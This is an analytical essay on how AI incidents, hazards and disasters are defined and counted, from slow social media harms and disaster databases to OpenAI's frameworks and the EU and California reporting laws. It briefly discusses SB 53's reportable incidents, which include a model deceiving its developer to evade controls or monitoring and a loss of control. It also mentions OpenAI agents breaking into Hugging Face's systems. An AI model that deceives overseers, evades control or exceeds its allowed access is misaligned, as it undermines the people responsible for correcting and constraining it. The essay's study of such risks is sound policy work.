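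Some of the incitement in Myanmar did not depend on Facebook's ranking of posts. The New York Times reported in 2018 that the military had run a propaganda operation on Facebook for years, and a commentary reposted by Transcend argues that this complicates the debate about the company's responsibility. In September 2017, people forwarded chain messages directly to each other on Facebook Messenger, warning Buddhists and Muslims of attacks by the other group. The army had also driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. Ranking probably made the hatred spread further, but nobody has shown how many deaths, if any, would not have happened without it.

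Facebook accepted BSR's main criticism in 2018. It banned the commander-in-chief and other military figures, and hired more reviewers who could read Burmese. Meta told Amnesty that it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and had given information to UN investigators. It also described improvements in moderation, but did not accept that its algorithms had contributed to the atrocities or that it owed the Rohingya compensation.

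The massacres in Myanmar happened on particular days, while the Facebook posts that contributed to them accumulated over years. The massacres would count even under a rule that only events can be disasters, but an investigator who looked only at those days would miss most of what Facebook did.

### The trials over social media and young people

In the American cases about teenagers, the alleged harm built up slowly. Thousands of young people, school districts and governments have sued social media companies for allegedly designing their products to encourage compulsive use. The plaintiffs focused on design because a US law, Section 230, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* lists endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications as the features at issue in the first trial.

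The plaintiff in that trial, a 20-year-old called Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said they had contributed to her depression, distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television, and that she had watched its short videos for an average of one minute a day. Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, a standard that allows for other causes.

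In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube were negligent and had failed to warn users. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports damages of $6 million, half of them punitive, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

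| Case | Result | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley against Meta and YouTube | $6 million | The trial judge upheld the verdict in June, and both companies have appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta over child safety | $375 million from a jury in March, and a further $567 million from a judge in August | Meta has appealed the jury's verdict |
| State attorneys general against Meta | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion in August | $5 billion depends on similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube |
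| Two teenagers against Snap and others | Settlements, the last during jury selection | No trial took place |

Novak Jones (2026), in *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, puts Meta's settlements with the states at a total of up to $18 billion, which probably includes a separate Texas deal worth about $1 billion. The lawyers expect the next test trials to begin in March 2027.

In October, a judge in another New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay a much larger penalty, $25 billion, for misleading people about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that the company plans to appeal. The case arose from a British consultancy's collection of Facebook users' data, and the penalty is not evidence of whether the apps harmed teenagers.

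The Los Angeles verdict is the best support so far for treating slow harm from social media as real, but it is weaker evidence about AI. An endless feed can be built with ordinary code, without AI. An AI recommendation system decides what appears in the feed, but the jurors were told to disregard the content that Kaley saw, so they could have ruled against the companies without deciding whether the AI did any damage. A new California law addresses recommendation systems more directly. From 1 January 2027, it will bar platforms from giving children under 16 certain features, including personalised feeds. Meta, TikTok and Google have sued to stop it, and *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the state has refused to postpone enforcement.

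Meta also denies that social media addiction exists, because the main American manual of mental disorders doesn't list it (Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026)). This is a fair objection to the word "addiction" but doesn't settle whether anyone was harmed. The manual didn't list pathological gambling until 1980, though gambling had ruined people long before. A better objection is that effects differ between people. One study that Li and colleagues cite found that social media use was associated with better mood in some adolescents, worse mood in others, and little or no difference in the rest. So Kaley's case can't show how much harm the apps did to teenagers in general.

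### The case for counting only events

There are good reasons to reserve the word "disaster" for events. An event has a date, so investigators know which records to collect and can compare the system before and after. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe how this allowed close study of the Uber crash in Tempe. Public investigators released detailed reports, and a later study identified 24 separate sources of risk in the case.

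Events are also easier to count, and claims about them are easier to disprove. If someone claims that an AI system derailed a train, showing that the train arrived safely refutes the claim. The claim that AI is eroding independent thought is much harder to refute. Without a rule that a disaster must be an event, people could call almost any unwelcome trend of the past decade an AI disaster, since AI spread during the same years.

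The strongest part of this case is the difficulty of attributing the harm. Loneliness may lead a person to talk to a chatbot more, the chatbot may make the person lonelier, or both. Several products may also contribute. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* reports that researchers who studied the phones of 1,803 young people estimated that a two-hour daily limit on Meta's apps would have affected 7.7% of them, while the same limit across five platforms would have affected 63.1%. If the harm comes from total time on all the apps, no single company or system caused it.

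But slow harms can be investigated too. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had no accident to reconstruct when they linked smoking to lung cancer. They compared the habits of hospital patients with and without the disease. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying AI in a similar way, by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. Richards and colleagues also point out that, in practice, most events in the AI Incident Database never get an investigation like the one in Tempe.

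Slow harms can be counted, but the count depends heavily on the method. In the New Mexico privacy case, jurors found that 26 statements by Meta were misleading and multiplied them by the size of their audiences, which produced more than 43 million violations in a state of about 2.1 million people. This total measures how many times the statements reached people, not how many people were harmed. *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026) reports the company's objection that the state had not proved that anyone was misled.

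### Slow violence

*Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), by the literary scholar Rob Nixon, makes the best-known case against focusing on events. Nixon was writing about pollution, deforestation and the long aftermath of war, and defined slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight". Poison that seeps into a village's water for thirty years may kill more people than an explosion, but it doesn't get the news coverage or the inquiry that an explosion does, and the victims are often too poor to make anyone pay attention.

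Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, applies Nixon's idea of slow violence to AI at three levels. First, people affected by AI systems are increasingly unable to understand what happened to them or hold anyone to account, which human rights are supposed to let them do. Second, the reasons behind particular rights, such as privacy and freedom of thought, start to weaken. Third, even a broad concept of human dignity fails to cover some of the new problems. *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) applies Nixon's idea to more physical harms, because the electricity, water and waste involved in answering a prompt affect other places and later generations, and the person who types it never sees them.

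A serious objection to the event rule is that if the largest harms from AI build up gradually, a definition of disaster limited to events will leave them out, and a low number of recorded disasters will look reassuring. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define incidents as events, so cumulative harms seldom appear in them, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns. Li and colleagues similarly argue that testing whether each answer is acceptable doesn't show that months of use are safe.

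The history of tobacco supports this argument. Smoking kills more than seven million people a year, far more than all plane crashes, and almost none of those deaths would prompt an investigation. We know the scale of this harm because epidemiologists measured it. Nobody has yet done the same for a slow harm from AI, so the largest harms may be the hidden ones, but this has not been shown. Researchers could at least study Teo's first level, for instance by asking how many people who challenge an automated decision ever receive an explanation. It is much less clear what would count as evidence that AI had damaged the foundations of human dignity. Li and colleagues sensibly propose that anyone alleging a slow harm should at least name the bad outcome and examine how it relates to the use of AI.

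### Drought and famine

Disaster researchers were counting harms that develop gradually long before AI. The UN, whose definition of a disaster closely resembles the OECD's draft, recognises "slow-onset" disasters such as drought, desertification and epidemic disease. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, lists droughts alongside earthquakes, even though droughts have no clear start date.

For famine, specialists agreed on thresholds. Under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, which UN agencies and aid groups use, an area is in famine if:

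- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished; and
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

These thresholds let officials date and declare a disaster that develops gradually, but the declaration can come after many people have died. The UN declared a famine in Somalia in July 2011. Researchers later estimated that about 258,000 people died in that crisis, roughly half of them before the declaration.

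Even so, disaster researchers don't count every slow harm. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen compared China's famine of 1958–61 with ordinary poverty in India. India had avoided famine since independence, but its normal death rate was so much higher than China's that it had more extra deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had caused in total. The famine is among the most famous disasters of the twentieth century, but the extra deaths in India have no name. A famine stands out from normal conditions, and chronic hunger is part of those conditions. Nixon would probably take this as support for his argument.

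A slow harm from AI could count as a disaster if conditions become clearly worse than an earlier baseline and pass a threshold that people chose before looking at the results. For social media, the measure could be the rate of self-harm or severe depression among teenagers. Researchers would still have to show that recommendation systems caused much of the rise, which is harder than showing that starvation comes from a lack of food. Nobody has set such a threshold for AI, so people who disagree about whether social media is a slow disaster have no agreed way to find out who is right.

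### Rights violations and discrimination

The OECD counts rights violations as harm, so a biased hiring program can cause an AI incident without physically hurting anyone. Definitions of catastrophe are usually narrower. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Under that definition, discrimination would count only if it could lead to death, injury or property damage on that scale.

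Putting a dollar value on rights violations doesn't solve this. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours, and the city later paid him $300,000. At $300,000 each, it would take more than 3,300 such arrests to reach $1 billion, and even then a court would probably treat them as separate incidents.

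A catastrophe threshold can reasonably leave out rights violations. Deaths can be added up, but it isn't obvious how many wrongful arrests equal one death, or whether the question makes sense. In addition, SB 53 targets rare, extreme dangers from frontier models, and other laws already prohibit discrimination. Vei and colleagues rank harms by severity instead of assigning them exact values, but they acknowledge that even the AI Incident Database's reviewers often rate the same incident differently.

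A threshold written for one law can exclude serious harms when people use it as a general test of whether a disaster has happened. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. More than a thousand children from affected families had gone into care. A test based on deaths and property would miss most of this harm, though one based on disruption to a society might well include it.

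Harm to rights could also have a numerical threshold, based on how many people a system wrongly accused, detained or denied something the law entitled them to. This would not require putting a monetary value on the harm. If the threshold were 10,000 people, Robodebt would exceed it more than forty times over, with roughly 433,000 people affected, though it may not count as AI.

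## How severe the harm must be, and whether it must have happened

A threshold such as 10,000 wrongly accused people uses a number to define how severe the harm must be. The OECD's draft instead uses a scale of five descriptive terms, two for harm that could happen and three for harm that has happened.

### The OECD's ladder

The examples in this table involve an imaginary hospital program that recommends drug doses.

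| OECD term | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident | Staff discover that the program sometimes doubles the dose of a mild antihistamine |
| Serious AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster | Staff discover that it sometimes recommends ten times the right dose of morphine |
| AI incident | Harm of any severity | A patient takes the double dose and is drowsy for a day |
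| Serious AI incident | A death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | A patient dies of the morphine |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope | Every hospital in a region uses the program, and the overdoses fill every intensive-care bed |

A single death is enough for a serious incident, so the Uber crash in Tempe qualifies. For infrastructure, Perset and Aranda require a disruption that is both serious and irreversible. A week-long blackout would not be irreversible, though it would probably still qualify because of the harm it did to people or property. Perset and Aranda leave most other judgements about seriousness to each country. There is no class between a serious incident and a disaster, so a crash that kills one pedestrian could be in the same class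 as a crash that kills all 189 people on an airliner.

An event can also belong in two classes, and recording only one loses information. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the actual harm was small, which makes the breach an AI incident at most. But agents that can do this could plausibly do serious damage elsewhere, so the breach is arguably a serious AI hazard too.

### Capacity to cope

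Perset and Aranda adapted their definition of a disaster from those of the UN and the Red Cross. The UN's 2009 definition required widespread losses that exceeded a community's ability to cope using its own resources. In February 2017 the General Assembly adopted a looser version, which appears in *Definition* by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). A disaster is now a serious disruption of a community or society "at any scale" that leads to human, material, economic or environmental losses. It results from a hazardous event combined with the community's exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The point about coping is now in the notes, where UNDRR says the effects "may test or exceed" a community's capacity.

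The OECD put the phrase about a community's capacity to cope back into the definition but kept the word "may". In a note, "may" is harmless because it means that some disasters overwhelm a community and others don't. As a condition, it is puzzling because almost any serious disruption may test someone's capacity to cope. The OECD probably meant that the community must at least have struggled, because otherwise the phrase adds nothing.

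If so, the same loss can be a disaster in one place and not in another. Hurricane Maria cost the Caribbean island of Dominica about $1.3 billion in 2017, more than twice its annual economic output, and the country needed outside help to recover. In the United States, which had 28 weather and climate disasters costing at least $1 billion each in 2023, the same loss would have been about 0.005% of that year's output.

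Whether an event counts as a disaster also depends on which community is considered. The murder of eight people in Tumbler Ridge overwhelmed the town, which has about 2,400 residents, but did not test the capacity of Canada, which has about 40 million.

A relative definition suits the people who invented it, because aid agencies need to know whether a place can manage alone and can't learn that from a death toll. It is less suitable for judging a technology. If the hospital program killed 30 patients in a rich city and 30 in a poor rural district, the district might have a disaster and the city only a serious incident, even though the software failed in the same way in both places. The program's maker could also improve its record by selling only to customers who can cope with its failures.

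A second weakness of the definition for AI is that victims may not belong to one community. The passengers on the Ethiopian Airlines flight came from more than 30 countries, and no country lost its capacity to function. UNDRR lists transport accidents among the events that can start a disaster, so it evidently doesn't mean to exclude them, but a crash fits the wording awkwardly. Software sold worldwide will often spread its harm even more thinly. A chatbot that contributed to 500 suicides in 50 countries might not disrupt any community larger than a family.

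### Thresholds in numbers

EM-DAT, the international disaster database, started from a similar idea. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* describes a disaster as a situation or event that "overwhelms local capacity" and requires outside help. That would be hard to establish for thousands of events, so the database uses simpler tests to decide what goes in. According to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, an event needs to meet only one of these:

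- at least ten people dead or missing;
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless;
- a call for international assistance or a declaration of emergency.

A bus crash that kills ten people in Tokyo qualifies as a disaster in the EM-DAT database, although Tokyo can cope with it. The criteria set no minimum financial loss, because EM-DAT's founders were interested in harm to people. The database also excludes conflict, violence and terrorism, and includes technological disasters only if they were unintended.

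OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which dangerous abilities to track in its models, sets a threshold hundreds of times higher. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The company also tracks a danger only if its harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which would leave out most of the slow harms that people attribute to social media.

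This version dates from April 2025 and may soon be replaced. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI sets a second, far lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. This framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. An accident that killed 100 people would be a catastrophe under this framework but would fall well short of "severe harm" under OpenAI's other one.

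Forecasters need a threshold so that someone can decide afterwards whether the prediction came true. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks about at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion in economic damage, in 2021 dollars. The combined estimate from 135 forecasters was 75%. Another Metaculus version requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, and 36 forecasters gave it 25%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the AI must also have behaved unexpectedly, and that disasters people ordered or negligently allowed don't count.

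Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that other users write, has a similar question with fuller rules, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*. Under those rules, each death counts as $10 million in losses, and the total must reach $1 billion. An accident with 60 deaths and $400 million in damage would meet that threshold, since 60 × $10 million is $600 million. The same accident would fail the Metaculus test, because it has neither 100 deaths nor $1 billion in damage.

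The other thresholds also imply an exchange rate between lives and money, though probably nobody intended one. OpenAI's governance framework treats 50 deaths as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million per death. The higher Metaculus question implies $200 million per death. If "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework implies $100 million per death. Relative to deaths, a financial loss therefore reaches the Manifold threshold much more easily than it meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

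"Economic damage" is ambiguous. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that the sudden popularity of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, had cut the value of technology companies by around $1 trillion. If falling share prices counted, DeepSeek's success would exceed OpenAI's threshold for severe harm several times over. Manifold's question excludes most market swings, but OpenAI's definition leaves open whether they count.

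### Five events against the thresholds

This table ignores the question of whether AI was the cause and compares only the losses.

| Threshold | 737 MAX crashes (346 deaths) | Minab (156 to 182 deaths) | Robodebt (A$1.76 billion claimed) | Uber test car (1 death) | Binance theft ($6.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: serious incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OECD: disaster | Doubtful | Very probably | Arguable | No | Doubtful |
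| EM-DAT | Yes | Enough deaths, but excluded as an act of war | Enough people, but not an accident | No | No |
| OpenAI's governance framework: over 50 deaths or $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Depends on what counts as a loss | No | Yes |
| Metaculus and Manifold: 100 deaths or $1 billion | Yes | Yes | Depends on what counts as a loss | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | No | No | No | No |

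All five events are serious incidents, but none comes close to OpenAI's "severe harm". The Binance theft would have needed to be about 32 times larger to reach $200 billion. Someone who reserves the word "disaster" for harm on that scale can therefore say that none of these events was one, without disputing AI's role in them.

Robodebt is the hardest case to classify. The demands came to roughly US$1.3 billion at the time, but the government collected only about A$751 million (US$560 million). The losses exceed $1 billion only if unpaid demands are counted. The government later refunded what it had collected, so the lasting financial loss could be counted as lower still. These figures leave out the distress of the people who received the demands and the suicides linked to them.

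The hackers now have the money Binance lost, so an economist might call the theft a transfer of wealth rather than damage to the economy. Manifold's question excludes market crashes that only move money around and soon recover, but it treats a large leak or service outage as damage. The table counts the theft as a loss because the victims lost the money.

### Adding up separate losses

Robodebt comes close to $1 billion only because the table lists it as one event. The average demand was about A$4,000, and nobody would list a single demand as a disaster. Adding them together seems right because the same policy and formula produced them all.

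The OECD's definitions allow this. They cover a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda explain that they chose the wording so that small incidents could accumulate into a serious one. OpenAI's governance framework counts only a single incident. Forecasters have tried several rules, which give different totals for the 737 MAX, whose two crashes were 132 days apart:

- Manifold's $1 billion question counts only a single event, so the larger crash gives 189 deaths.
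- Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* counts harm within three days, which also gives 189.
- Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* adds deaths from the same AI problem over several months but doesn't combine unrelated disasters. That gives 346.
- Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* combines deaths from different AI systems within a year, so the total would be 346 plus any other deaths caused by AI in that period.

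Rules like these are hard to make consistent. The first question excludes cumulative damage, but its author lists a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves as an example that would qualify, and those deaths would almost certainly happen one at a time.

Counting the two crashes separately or together makes no difference to the table, because each killed more than 100 people and together they killed far fewer than thousands. It would matter if the threshold were 200 deaths, because only the combined toll would reach it.

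Adding up the deaths caused by the same fault is the most sensible rule for judging a technology. The second 737 MAX crash was more than bad luck, because by then Boeing and the regulator knew how the first had happened. Listing the two crashes as unrelated accidents would hide that. Shared faults should matter even more for AI, since millions of people can use copies of the same model on the same day.

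It is hard to decide what counts as the same fault, because a vague enough description can turn almost any set of failures into one disaster. Of the cases in the table, "MCAS relied on one sensor" describes only the two crashes, while "people relied on a computer that had bad data" may also describe Minab.

Small harms from a widely used system should count towards a disaster only to the extent that they exceed what would have happened without it. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose one company's software drove every car in the country and reduced deaths by four fifths. About 8,000 people would still die each year in crashes involving that software, and added together, those deaths would meet OpenAI's figure of "thousands". But the software would prevent about 32,000 deaths a year, so it would be perverse to call this an AI disaster.

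### A disaster that did not happen

Every threshold so far requires an actual loss, which excludes some frightening near misses. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to advise his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He later admitted that he had not been sure. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

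It is debatable whether the warning system was AI, as it is for the Vincennes's combat system. If it was, the OECD would class the alarm as a serious AI hazard. The alarm killed nobody, so it would not be an AI incident, let alone a disaster.

The answer is less certain under the AI Incident Database's rules, which count a near harm if something outside the AI system prevented the damage. Petrov's case fits if the system was only the satellites and the computer, but the database's editors also regard the people and procedures around the software as part of an AI system. Since Petrov's job was to assess alarms, one could argue on that view that the system included a safeguard that worked. That seems too generous, because Petrov believed that another officer might well have passed the warning on as genuine, so his being on duty that night was closer to luck than to a safeguard.

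### The case for counting near misses

The main reason to count near misses is that people can learn from them before anyone dies. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA began running one in 1976, and pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes to it in confidence.

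The 737 MAX also had a near miss the evening before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down, and they landed safely. They left that step out of their written report, and the next morning's crew didn't know about it. A full report might have saved the 189 people who died in the crash.

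Near misses are most valuable for disasters that are too rare or too terrible to study directly. Accidental nuclear war, for example, has never happened, so researchers have no cases to learn from. Some harms that people fear from frontier models are similar, because waiting for the first example would defeat the purpose of keeping records.

Mature high-risk industries such as aviation routinely monitor near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They warn that information about dangerous conditions and behaviour may therefore go uncollected.

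### The case against

Near misses can far outnumber disasters in any count that includes both. NASA's aviation safety reporting system receives around 100,000 reports a year, most of them about minor problems, while fatal airline crashes in the United States are rare. Adding the two together would make American aviation look much more dangerous than it is. The number of reports also rises when people become more willing to make them, so the count can grow even as the industry becomes safer.

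A more basic objection is that calling an event a near miss requires a guess about what would otherwise have happened. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and Soviet leaders would have had to order an attack before radar failed to confirm it. In 2006 Russia's mission to the UN said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have considered using nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the claim may be true.

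The size of the near miss depends almost entirely on a guess about how likely the alarm was to start a nuclear war. Suppose the war would have killed 200 million people. If the chance was one in 1,000, the expected toll was 200,000 deaths, more than a thousand times the toll at Minab. If the chance was one in ten million, the expected toll was 20. Historians can make one estimate of the chance seem more reasonable than another, but they cannot measure it.

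For AI, guesses about what might have happened could turn almost anything into a near disaster. A chatbot that gives one user wrong medical advice might have given it to a million. The OECD's test of what could "plausibly" happen excludes only the most far-fetched cases. Perset and Aranda narrow it somewhat by specifying that a hazard can lie in particular elements of an AI model's design, training or use, rather than simply being the model in general.

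These objections are good reasons to leave near misses out of a count of disasters, but not to leave them unrecorded. Investigators who study the Lion Air aircraft's earlier flight need to know what the sensor did and how the crew recovered, which doesn't require estimating how many people could have died. A separate record can hold those facts without adding hypothetical deaths to the disaster count.

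Even a separate count of near misses would be a poor measure of trends, because near misses are much easier to conceal than deaths. An airliner crash leaves wreckage and grieving families, whereas the Soviet government kept Petrov's alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

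## What reporting laws count

Governments can make concealment riskier by requiring companies to report certain events and fining those that don't. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for AI. Legislatures have to decide in advance which events a company must report, to whom and by when, whereas a database editor can judge each case as it arrives. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Parts of the EU's law are in force, though lawyers could reasonably disagree about which.

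### The EU's "serious incident"

Sidhu and colleagues quote the AI Act's definition in full. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
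- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's list resembles the OECD's but leaves out harm to communities, and it counts a breach of rights only if the breach violates EU law. The clause on rights is the only one that doesn't require serious harm. On the wording alone, it could count as a serious incident if a hiring program unlawfully rejected one applicant because of her age.

An event counts as a serious incident only if the harm has happened. If a hospital's software recommends fatal doses of morphine and the hospital discovers this before anyone takes one, there is no serious incident. A different article of the Act requires the software's maker to tell the authorities about a known risk, so they may still learn of it.

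The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) covers only high-risk systems and requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report incidents. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for an irreversible disruption of infrastructure.

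The Act doesn't define "incident or malfunctioning". The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* invited comments on a draft explanation until 7 November 2025, and Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* lists the draft's examples: misclassification, a significant drop in accuracy, unexpected behaviour and downtime. Including downtime means that an AI system could cause a serious incident by not running, if a hospital had come to depend on it.

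Several exclusions narrow the duty further. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts research and testing before a product's release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Article 73 doesn't cover the AI in cars and aircraft, which have their own safety legislation. If a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Lyon, as Uber's did in Tempe, the AI Act would not require a report. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of rights, because manufacturers already report deaths under older rules. A program that recommends drug doses would probably be a medical device, so any deaths it caused would be missing from the AI Act's figures.

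### Whether the EU duty applies yet

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of its rules on high-risk AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before most of those rules were due to apply, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems with a listed high-risk use now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems inside regulated products have until August 2028.

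It is less clear whether the duty to report was also postponed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security incidents that involve AI agents, states that Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026 even though the other high-risk requirements don't. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, which supports this reading. But according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and section 1 contains the article that determines which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so there is nothing to report. A regulator could answer that the EU could have postponed Article 73 as well but didn't. Both arguments are reasonable, so a cautious company would report.

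### The EU's duty for the largest models

The postponement doesn't affect the Act's separate duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the model's provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty doesn't depend on how people use the model. Ordinary conversation is not a high-risk use, but if a chatbot built on one of these models contributed to a user's suicide, the model's provider might still have to report the death.

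Article 55 sets no number of days, so the deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can choose to sign. Pustozerova and colleagues call the code's commitment on serious incidents the EU's most operationally detailed instrument on the subject. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the same deadlines for infrastructure, deaths and other harm as Article 73, and adds a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model. The company then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

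The five-day deadline fits the Act awkwardly because a cyberattack isn't one of the Act's four classes of harm. An attack that permanently shuts down a power station would qualify as damage to infrastructure. An attack that only copies some files might not qualify, although the code was evidently meant to make companies report at least some breaches of that sort.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers AI models based on how much computing power was used to train them, regardless of what they are used for. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Every company that trains one has to report critical safety incidents, but the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation.

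Much of the law rests on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
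- acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that, from a person, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes harm from information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model didn't contribute materially. It also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" and falls in share prices. Under a separate clause, the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

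A company must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

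Deception is the only kind of incident that must be reported even when it causes no harm. No other part of the definition resembles a near miss, and deception covers only a narrow range of near misses. If a frontier model openly ignored its instructions and engineers stopped it just before it caused an explosion, no one would have to report it.

Under these thresholds, a minor injury can be reportable when very large damage is not. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke one person's wrist, the developer would have to report it, although the law doesn't define "loss of control". The developer would not have to report $900 million of damage by the same model if nobody was hurt or deceived, because the clauses on weights and loss of control require an injury and the catastrophic threshold is $1 billion.

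SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The second definition, in the law's whistleblower protections, helps determine which employees are protected. Under that definition, the theft of a model's weights counts if it leads to any property damage, however small. An employee could therefore be responsible for assessing the risk of "critical safety incidents" that the employer would not have to report.

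The company must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the company discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a quite different law. The State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, set its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve one of the same classes of weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.

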